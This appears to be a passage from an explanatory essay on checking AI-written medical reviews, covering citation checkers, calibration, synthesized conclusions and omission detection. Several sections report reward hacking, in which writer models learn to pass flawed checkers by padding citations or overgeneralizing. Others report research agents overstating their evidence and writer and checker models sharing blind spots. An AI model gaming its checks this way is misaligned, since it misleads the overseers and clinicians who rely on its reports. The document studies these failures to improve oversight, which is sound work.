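Goo and colleagues use a statistical method called conformal calibration to set how strict the checker is. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the checker has scored each one for how well supported it looks. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, the software takes the 90th-lowest score as its threshold and flags anything at or below it. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to fall at any of 100 places in the ranking, and the software will flag it at 90 of them.

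With *n* known unsupported citations and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker must flag more supported citations to achieve the same catch rate.

With a target catch rate of 90%, the method flagged between 2.5% and 6.1% of citations, depending on which system had written the answers. But Goo and colleagues had set the threshold using easy cases, in which the passage came from the right paper but didn't answer the question. When they tested the same threshold on 71 claims whose passages discussed the same subject but contradicted the claim, it caught only 37%. Catching 90% of these would require flagging about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers.

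Goo and colleagues consider these 71 cases close to the hardest a checker would face, so ordinary errors probably fall somewhere in between. Even so, in a review with 400 citations, the doctor might have to read anywhere from 10 to 184 flagged citations, and reading 184 would take more than three hours.

A low flag rate can also mean that a checker is missing unsupported citations. If 10% of citations are unsupported, a checker must flag at least 9% of all citations to catch 90% of the unsupported ones.

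### Four hundred citations

Suppose that 10% of a review's 400 citations are unsupported. The checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Supported | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| All citations | 54 | 346 | 400 |

The doctor can read the 54 flagged citations in about an hour and will find 36 errors. Reading 54 citations chosen at random would reveal only about five errors. Of the 346 citations that passed, just over 1% are unsupported.

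Some tools can realistically catch close to 90% of problem claims. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker for legal answers found 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right. The researchers calculated both figures from 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, so the results exclude disputed cases.

The table doesn't show which four errors the checker missed. Checkers find some errors harder than others, so the four may not be typical of the 40, and some unsupported citations may have more than a one-in-ten chance of passing. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports. In 85% of their disagreements with an AI checker, the checker had accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher had not. The models in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) were better at noticing that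 a court decision contradicted a claim than that it didn't address the claim.

A checker can also be too strict. When Zhang and Abernethy gave GPT-4o excerpts from the sources, it caught 87% of unsupported citations but recognized only 35% of fully supported ones. Checkers with different models or instructions can err in opposite directions, so a hospital would need to measure the errors of the one it uses.

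### Training a writer to pass the check

A developer can also use the checker's verdicts as a reward when training the writer. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose reward came partly from an AI judge, which scored each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Such training discourages the errors the judge catches. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that it also reinforces errors the judge accepts, so the reward can rise while the work gets worse.

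Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model to answer medical and science questions while another model checked its answers against lists of criteria. Three stronger models then judged the same answers. When the checker was weak (GPT-4o-mini), all three judges rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

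Both checkers gave undeserved credit in the same ways. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or were only on the right topic. These criteria did not concern citations, but the failures resemble VeriCite's partial evidence and over-generalization. A writer that learned to exploit them would make claims slightly broader than its sources support rather than invent claims.

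A model can also exploit a checker by padding its citations. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a computer's access rules had allowed or blocked an action. The rules were programs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case. One flawed checker gave full marks if the cited facts were enough to explain the decision, even if the model had added irrelevant ones.

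After training with this checker, the model received an average score of 0.940 from it, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one case, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training with an exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.871. Random checking errors only weakened the training, and an AI judge did no harm in this task. The damage therefore depends on whether the checker has a weakness that the model can exploit, as well as on how often the checker is wrong.

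Developers of AI systems that cite sources have met similar problems. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a penalty to stop an agent from citing every document it retrieves. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), one training reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that an AI writer can also raise its reward by giving less detail.

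Suppose the review still has 40 unsupported citations after training, but they are now like the 71 hard cases, of which the checker caught only 37%. The checker would catch about 15 and miss 25. With the same 18 false alarms, the total number of flags would fall from 54 to 33. The review would look better to anyone counting flags, but it would have just as many errors, and the doctor would miss six times as many as before.

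### Blind spots that the writer and checker share

Even without such training, the checker may miss the writer's errors because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

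Checking against a source should help, because the checker can read the passage instead of relying on memory, but AI judges sometimes rely on memory anyway. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answers with different ones and told the judges to grade by them. Even strong judges often failed to do so when their own knowledge conflicted with the reference. Similarly, if a writer and checker both associate a drug with kidney damage, the writer might say that trial 23 found kidney damage, and the checker might accept the claim even though the trial's report never mentions kidneys.

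Adding a second checker helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At the same 10% rate, two checkers from the same family would both accept 4.2% of false claims, and two from different families would both accept 3.3%.

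A second checker is useful, but choosing one from another company adds little. In the experiments, pairs of checkers from different model families both accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs from the same family, depending on how the researchers read the models' internal activity. The checkers were judging fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more closely linked when one model judges another's writing.

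They also suggest a test that needs no human labels. If a checker accepts both the claim that patients over 65 benefited less than younger patients and the claim that they benefited more, it must be wrong at least once. But the test can't detect a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

### Reading some of the citations that passed

Human spot checks can reveal errors that the models share. But a doctor who reads only flagged citations will find false alarms and no misses, so some checks should cover citations that passed. Reading 30 of those, chosen at random, would take about half an hour. In the first version of the 400-citation review, where four unsupported citations passed, the doctor would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one. In the version where 25 unsupported citations passed, the chance would be about 89%.

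Spot checks by people can also correct a checker's estimate of how many statements are supported by their citations. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical overviews, a checker rated 47.1% of statements as supported by their cited pages. After people judged 100 statements, the researchers used the checker's error rates to correct that figure to 56.7%. With so few human judgements, the plausible range was still wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

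For unsupported citations, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first version of the review, this gives (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%. After the writer has learned to pass the check, the checker flags only 8.25% of citations. If we still assumed a 90% catch rate, we would estimate that 3.8% of citations were unsupported, although the true share was still 10%.

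The hospital would therefore need to remeasure the catch rate whenever the writer changed. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling about 200 flagged citations from the system in use. Including citations that passed would be safer, because a sample of only flagged ones leaves out the errors the checker misses.

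## Conclusions that no single source states

The checkers described so far compare a claim with a passage, but there may be no single passage to compare with the review's statement that the drug's effect fades with time. People commission reviews largely to get conclusions that the individual sources don't contain. The fifth premise of the argument for pointers, that every important claim in a text comes with an exact place in a source, is therefore most doubtful for the sentences the doctor most wants to read.

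A synthesis is a claim drawn from several passages, none of which states it. Some syntheses add almost nothing to their sources, while others supply most of the reasoning themselves:

| Type | Sentence in the review | What the passages leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two facts | Trials 4 and 9 both lasted six months. | Almost nothing |
| Arithmetic | Trials 4 and 9 enrolled 500 patients between them. | Whether any patient took part in both |
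| Comparison across definitions | More patients responded to the drug in trial 4 than in trial 9. | Whether "responded" meant the same thing in both |
| Causal explanation | The benefit fades because the body gets used to the drug. | Whether something else explains the pattern |
| Overall assessment | The drug is a good option for most patients. | What counts as a good option |

The doctor can check the first sentence by opening two pointers. To check the second, the doctor must also add the numbers, and the total would be wrong if trial 9 followed up patients from trial 4. The percentages in the third could both be exact, but comparing them would be worthless if trial 4 counted anyone whose pain fell by 30% while trial 9 required a fall of 50%. The last two sentences depend on medical knowledge or values that the reports may not contain.

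Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that the usual verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" hides differences in how answers use their sources. They asked four commercial AI systems for the revenue of a fictional company whose report put "total revenue" at $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure and another rounded it. A third called it "revenue", which assumes that the person asking meant total revenue. The report supported all the answers, but they handled the figure in different ways. If someone asks whether the company is doing well, the AI also has to decide what doing well means.

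One proposal is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a set of support relations, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on extra assumptions. For example, if a source states that the cat sat on the mat, it follows that the cat is able to sit, but concluding that an animal sat on the mat requires the further assumption that cats are animals. These labels could help readers see which sentences need the most scrutiny.

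This is a research proposal, and nobody has yet tested the labels on readers. Sarkar and colleagues also point out that almost any inference seems to need an unstated premise, so there could be too many assumptions for the labels to be useful.

### Two good pointers and a bad conclusion

Suppose the review concludes that most patients with chronic back pain benefit from the drug, and cites two reports. Report A found that the drug reduced pain in adults over 60. Report B found that most patients with chronic back pain are over 60. Both quotations are exact, and nothing in the surrounding text changes their meaning. But the conclusion needs several premises that neither passage supplies:

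1. Most of the over-60s in report A benefited, rather than a minority who improved enough to shift the average.
2. Those who benefit make up more than half of all patients, once we count the younger ones.
3. The over-60s in report A were like those in report B, for example in how severe their pain was.
4. The patients in report B are typical of the patients the conclusion is about.

The first premise is false if 30% of the older patients improved by five points and the rest didn't improve at all. Their average pain score would still have fallen by 1.5 points. The second premise can be false even when the first is true. If 60% of patients are over 60 and 70% of that group benefited, the older patients who benefited make up only 42% of all patients. The conclusion would then be true only if more than 20% of younger patients also benefited, and report A's finding doesn't cover younger patients.

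A doctor who opens both pointers will find that the review has described each report accurately. But pointers only help a reader check the claims that go into a synthesis, not whether its conclusion follows from them. Overseeing a synthesis therefore still involves judging its reasoning, as it would without sources, but with fewer facts to dispute.

That exception is valuable because an opponent can ask how many of the older patients improved, or show the doctor the 42% calculation, which takes less than a minute to follow. Neither side has to argue about what the reports contain. This works well when the inference is short, but in a long argument the flaw may be as hard to find as in the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

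### When the obvious part checks out

AI checkers can also miss a bad inference when the facts around it are right. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, suspected that models often check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole if that part has support. Existing tests couldn't reveal this because their false claims usually had one conspicuous error, such as a wrong number, so a model that checked nothing else would still reject them.

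The researchers built harder false claims from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. Starting from a true claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the source, three relationships between those facts and three conclusions based on the relationships. It then altered one relationship or conclusion, without changing the five facts, and wrote a false claim that matched the alteration. For example, a chart showed one system scoring far above another at a single noise level, and the false claim extended this lead to most noise levels. One of the researchers reviewed the 685 claims and kept 583.

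The table gives averages for eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

| Source | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Harder false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 80.4% | 90.3% | 81.3% |
| Tables | 73.9% | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Charts | 65.8% | 86.0% | 72.6% |

Every model did worse on the harder claims for all three kinds of source. With trial reports, the share of false claims they accepted rose from 9.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.4 lost only two to five percentage points, and newer models may lose less. But GPT-5.4 also rejected 44% of the true claims about charts, so some of its success came from a tendency to reject claims whether or not they were true.

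The researchers then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, which made no consistent difference. Adding the relationships between the facts helped somewhat, and adding the correct conclusions brought the models close to perfect scores on trial reports and tables. This is unsurprising, because a model that has the right conclusion only needs to notice that the claim differs from it. The first result suggests that pointers would not reliably help, since they provide roughly the same thing as a list of relevant facts.

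Different instructions didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the source supported every part of it, and in one version also told it to list the parts first. The model caught more false claims but rejected more true ones. When they told it to reject only claims that the source contradicted, it caught fewer false claims and rejected fewer true ones. They conclude that instructions change how strict a model is, but don't make it much better at telling true claims from false ones.

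Some of the harder claims may test thoroughness more than reasoning. For example, one false claim about a breast cancer trial was that women of any ethnic background could enrol. The trial report had a line restricting enrolment to Japanese women, so a checker could reject the claim without combining any facts. An opponent could expose this kind of error by quoting the relevant line. The conclusion that most patients benefit is harder to refute, because no line in report A or report B contradicts it.

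### How often research agents overreach

These tests used claims that researchers had deliberately made false. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) instead examined conclusions from research reports written by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI searched all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third AI scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it materially overstated the evidence.

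On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. An AI assigned these scores, and the percentages may be too high. A person who also scored a sample of the conclusions gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that the AI had scored 3 or more.

A recurring fault was combining separate findings into a stronger one. One report claimed that three techniques for running language models more efficiently would together keep even an enormous model fast. The sources showed that each technique could save work in some settings, but none tested all three together. Each technique can also add overhead. A reader who checked each technique separately would have found support for it and might have missed that no source supported the claim about combining them.

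The agents may also have missed qualifications because they didn't open most of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

### Following a conclusion back through the notes

An AI that does read all 40 reports might summarize each one, then summarize groups of summaries, and write the review from those. A qualification can disappear at any step. For example, "most patients at these two clinics are over 60" could become "most patients are over 60" before the AI draws any conclusion from it.

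Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built *VeriTrail*, a checker that works backwards through these intermediate texts. It takes a claim from the final text and looks for relevant sentences in the notes that the AI used to write that text. A language model decides whether those sentences fully support the claim. The checker then repeats the process on the material that the notes came from. It stops when it reaches the original documents or after a set number of negative verdicts in a row. The user gets a trail of exact sentences and, for many unsupported claims, the stage where the error probably entered.

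The method was tested on 734 claims from AI summaries of 22 novels and 560 claims from AI answers based on 1,479 news articles. In the table, "caught" is the share of unsupported claims that the method flagged, and "flags right" is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Method | Novels: caught | Novels: flags right | News: caught | News: flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
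| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o, given the passages most similar to the claim | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the sources | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |

VeriTrail also used GPT-4o in this comparison. All these models are old, and a current one might do much better when given all the sources.

Working backwards can save a lot of reading. For the news articles, the system had produced over 100,000 intermediate texts, and VeriTrail examined at most about 1% of all the texts for an average claim. For the novels, it examined 38% to 47%. Further tests suggested that tracing claims through the intermediate texts improved accuracy on the news articles but not on the novels, where the gain came from having a language model choose the evidence.

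For the novels, about four-fifths of the errors that VeriTrail located entered when the AI merged summaries, not when it first summarized the text. This suggests that combining material is riskier than condensing it. However, the locations come from VeriTrail's own verdicts, so they are only as reliable as those verdicts.

People often disagreed about the news claims too. Agreement among the five annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49, the same as Jacovi and colleagues found for support judgements about single steps. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator reported doubt, and 0.38 for the rest. There may be no clear right answer for many of these claims.

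Some of VeriTrail's mistakes were bad inferences. One summary described a character named Charlie as eager to see her husband Harry, and VeriTrail inferred from her eagerness that they were married. It also rejected a claim that the stories of three women in a novel were connected, because the evidence was subtle and scattered through the book.

Even an example that Metropolitansky and Larson use to explain joint support has a small gap. One note mentions that a company acquired a startup in 2020, a second mentions another acquisition that year, and a third says the company's acquisition strategy focuses on expanding into healthcare. Metropolitansky and Larson take the three notes together as support for the claim that the company bought two startups as part of that expansion. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that neither purchase was an exception to the strategy. The trail would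 lead the doctor to all three notes, but the doctor would still have to decide whether to accept that assumption.

### Stating, labelling or forbidding inferences

The writer could be required to state every step. For the conclusion that most patients benefit, the review would have to give the share of older patients who improved, and the number's absence would be obvious. This would make the review more useful and easier to check, but longer. If 30 conclusions each needed four extra premises of 20 words, the doctor would spend ten minutes just reading them.

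With an opponent, the doctor would have to judge only the disputed step, so the work could still grow slowly with the number of reports. The rules would have to let the opponent object to a premise the writer left out, because that is where the two-report argument fails. Without an opponent, the doctor would need the length and result of every trial to check that the effect fades. That means 80 pointers and nearly an hour and a half of reading for 40 trials, and ten times as much for 400.

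Demanding explicit reasoning is also easier than checking it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for AI-written research papers under which conclusions must follow from other claims "through verifiable reasoning". Its audit checks whether the scores are reproducible, whether the code breaks the task's rules, whether the cited works exist and whether the described method matches the code. It does not check whether a conclusion follows from the results. The paper's writing system includes an AI critic that looks for exaggerated claims, but then someone has to trust the critic's reasoning.

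A checker could refuse to fill any gaps. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, allows its AI checker to count several sources as joint support but not to "infer missing premises". A checker that followed this rule would reject the conclusion that most patients benefit. If it applied the rule literally, it would also reject the claim that an animal sat on the mat. Someone has to decide which premises are too obvious to state, and careful readers may disagree.

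Labelling inferences requires less of the writer. *TROVE* (2025) distinguishes quotation, compression (condensing one or more source sentences) and inference, which relies on something the source implies but doesn't state. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing answers and attaching the source sentences and one of these labels to each sentence. The best of 14 existing models scored 44.6 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 17.9, while a small model trained for the task scored 51.2. Most models handled quotations much better than inferences. The scoring was harsh, though, because models got no credit for citing a different source sentence that supported the claim equally well.

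Labelling claims as quotations or inferences adds hardly any reading and keeps the conclusions in the review. The labels are also fairly easy to check. If a writer labels an inference as a quotation, the doctor can open the cited passage and see that it doesn't state the claim. The doctor could then leave most of the quotations to software and concentrate on the inferences. But the labels wouldn't make the inferences any easier to judge. If 20 of the review's 200 claims were inferences and each took four minutes to judge, the doctor would still need 80 minutes for them.

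Forbidding synthesis would make the fifth premise true, but the doctor would have to combine the 40 trials alone, as with a review made only of quotations, and the work would grow with every new report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents are useful only if checking their work takes much less effort than producing it. Under a ban on synthesis, the doctor would still have to produce the most difficult part.

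A milder rule would allow conclusions that don't overstate the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two agents the full text of the documents they cited and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone helped nearly as much. The new reports were 30% to 40% longer, and their conclusions tended to keep the main point but drop absolute language and add limitations.

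Under this rule, the review might state that the drug reduced average pain in a trial of adults over 60, the age group that includes most patients with chronic back pain. The doctor could check that statement by following two pointers, but would still need other evidence to estimate how many patients benefit.

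## What a faithful text leaves out

Suppose a drug put two patients in trial 31 in hospital with liver failure, and the AI's review reports every benefit in the 40 trial reports but none of the harms. Each of the review's 200 sentences has a pointer, every quotation is exact and fair to its context, and no conclusion goes beyond its sources. The doctor could check all 200 sentences, find nothing wrong, and buy the drug without learning about the liver failure.

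An omission is something in the sources that a reader would need but that is missing from the text. A claim-by-claim check can't find one, because each check starts from a claim in the review. The doctor can trace even a misleading quotation to its report, but nothing in the review points to the liver failures on page 9 of trial 31.

Omissions are common in AI summaries of medical records. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

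Checking for support may even encourage omission, since a deleted sentence can't fail a check. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured support and coverage separately. A small model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions taken from published papers, and Chaganti compared its citations with those in the papers. When the model saw 1,500 rather than 400 characters of each source it had found, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%, but the model still cited only about 40% of the papers' sources. Repairs that dropped or reattached citations on weak claims raised the support rate but lowered the share of the papers' sources that were cited. Support can therefore improve while measured coverage gets worse, although a paper's reference list is only a rough guide to what a brief needs.

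### Is it missing, and does it matter?

A review has to leave things out. At 20 words a sentence, this one is 4,000 words long, less than 2% of the length of the reports. So the doctor needs to know both whether a fact is missing and whether it was important enough to include.

Someone who already knows about the two liver failures can check whether the review mentions them by reading it, which takes 17 minutes, or by searching it for "liver". Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A hospital choosing a drug needs to know about the liver failures, while a researcher studying why patients drop out of trials may not.

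A fact can also be partly missing. If the review described side effects as "generally mild", it would cover the topic without telling the doctor about the liver failures. *Beyond Omission* (2026) scored three models' answers in English and Bengali and separated missing content from content that was wrong or insufficient. The number of critical omissions did not clearly differ between the languages, but two of the models did worse in Bengali on broader measures. A supervisor who counts only complete omissions could overlook a lot of vague writing.

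### Comparing a copy with its original

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could find omissions without having to judge their importance. Each model received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and was asked to list exactly the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. A score of 100 would mean listing every missing line and nothing else.

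More recent scores are scarce. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the 14 models in the original study. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on reproducing benchmarks, re-ran the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which is now old.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
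| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, in *Croissant Tasks* | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4–44.7, depending on the prompt |

Models now look close to solving the poem and number tasks, though not the code-change task. But a different prompt nearly doubled Claude 4 Sonnet's score on code, so part of the difficulty may come from how the test presents the task.

The same models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. On missing lines, those three averaged 45.5 for the poems and 32.0 for the code.

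They suggest that a language model misses omissions because it works by attending to pieces of text, and a gap has no text to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the other two models improved by 17 and 22 points.

A simple program could solve the benchmark by comparing the two texts line by line. That method wouldn't work on the drug review, because the review isn't a copy of the reports with some lines deleted. Fu and colleagues therefore warn that a model that solved their benchmark might still handle omissions badly elsewhere.

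### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

AI "scribes" now draft notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, and a second AI often checks the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these AI judges notice when a note leaves out something that matters to the doctor.

For that they needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as complete originals, because all 98 that the researchers audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. So they built their own pairs:

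1. An AI listed the facts in a transcript without seeing the note.
2. Three AI critics audited the list.
3. The researchers used the list to correct and complete the note.
4. They made a copy and removed one fact from it or, for comparison, added or altered something.
5. A panel of AI models checked each removal.

When the researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, the AI recovered 646 of 650 facts. Removing a fact was harder than listing it. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel. The others failed mostly because the note still conveyed the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. Of the final 500 pairs, 298 had an omission and 202 had added or altered content. In some of the omission pairs, a fragment or restatement of the fact was deliberately left in.

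The researchers then tried eight designs for an AI judge, combining three choices. They told it to check only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it either once or eight times.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

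In practice a judge sees only one version of a note and has no second version to compare it with. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges that checked completeness and answered yes or no flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

The usual remedies did little. Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised the paired score on omissions by between 0.01 and 0.05. One judge that the researchers use in production had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its instructions, but deleting it didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share it caught to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes, and its paired score was only 0.56. An automatic search for better wording found some apparent improvements, but none held up on new consultations.

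These judges came from one family of models and had to answer without reasoning first, to keep costs realistic. On a smaller set of notes, letting one of them reason at length raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini judge caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. So the near-chance results are better evidence about cheap checking than about the best checking available. All of these judges still found added or altered content much more easily than omissions.

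People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the other errors. This is a reason to doubt that omissions are uniquely hard for everyone, but the task was different and the physicians still missed most of the omissions, so the study doesn't justify relying on a quick human read.

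### Turning a gap into a list of checks

A judge can answer "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" by searching the note. The open question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues found two methods that convert this open question into many specific ones.

One method uses a sequence of separate AI calls. The first AI lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second AI audits the list and grades how serious it would be to omit each fact. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. In the other method, a single prompt has the judge list the facts and check them one by one. The automatic search had already written this prompt, but it worked well only when the judge had enough space to reason.

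| Method | Paired score: added or altered content | Paired score: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate calls, one verdict per fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much and catches more, but returns only a low score. The separate calls identify the missing fact, so the doctor doesn't have to reread everything. But they are poor at detecting added content, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A supervisor using them would need a separate check of what the text does say.

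The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact, the score rose to 0.79. How the software combined the verdicts also mattered. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A rule that reacts to a single missing critical fact preserves the information lost in averaging.

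Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods did worst when the note restated the removed fact elsewhere. The separate calls flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look, though one could argue that nothing is missing from these notes. A review that mentioned the liver failures only in a footnote about how trial 31 ended would pass the same test.

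The false-alarm rates also rose on real notes from commercial scribes. The separate calls flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier panel had found no fault, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those notes probably had omissions that the panel had missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of notes with a known omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

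Naming the item doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 pictures from which the researchers had removed an essential part. The models recognized that the part wasn't visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the pictures, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.9%, compared with 97.6% for people. The test used images rather than text, but a checker that expects every drug review to discuss side effects might similarly fail to notice when one doesn't.

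Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking the question in words. They take one fact in the source, replace it with a plausible alternative, and measure how much less likely a language model finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary given the original source) − ℓ(summary given the altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose a source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and the researchers change the source to say two thirds. A summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" should become less likely. The likelihood of a summary that says only "a large share" should hardly change, which suggests that the summary left the figure out.

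They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries with four open models, measuring the chance that the method rates a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it. That chance was 0.76 to 0.83 when they averaged over up to three replacements for each fact, and 0.71 to 0.78 when they used one.

But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also made summaries less likely. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the single-replacement scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, not far above guessing. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, and a review that paraphrases freely would be hard to assess. The method also doesn't choose which facts to test, so someone has to supply them.

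### Who writes the list

The list of facts can also leave something out. If the AI that lists the facts in trial 31 misses the liver failures, every later check will pass even though they are missing.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the full list. In one test, models saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Scores rose with model size, from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the words that fit. When reviewing lists, models also caught more of the wrong entries (30%) than of the missing ones (9%), after false alarms were subtracted.

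Reasoning almost closed the gap between judging and listing for GPT-5.1 when the rule was that simple. But no rule that simple identifies what a hospital needs to know about a drug. The result from the AI that recovered 646 of 650 facts from short consultations is more encouraging, but that AI had to list the material facts in one conversation, not pick out the few that matter from 40 reports.

Someone has to pick out the omissions that matter, because the list of missing facts grows with the sources. At 38 facts per report, the 40 reports would yield 1,520 facts. If the review stated 200 of them, 1,320 would be missing. At a minute each, the doctor would need 22 hours to decide which of those mattered, which is longer than reading the reports would take. With 400 reports, the total would be 15,200 facts. An AI can check whether the review states each one, but someone still has to decide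 which missing facts the doctor sees.

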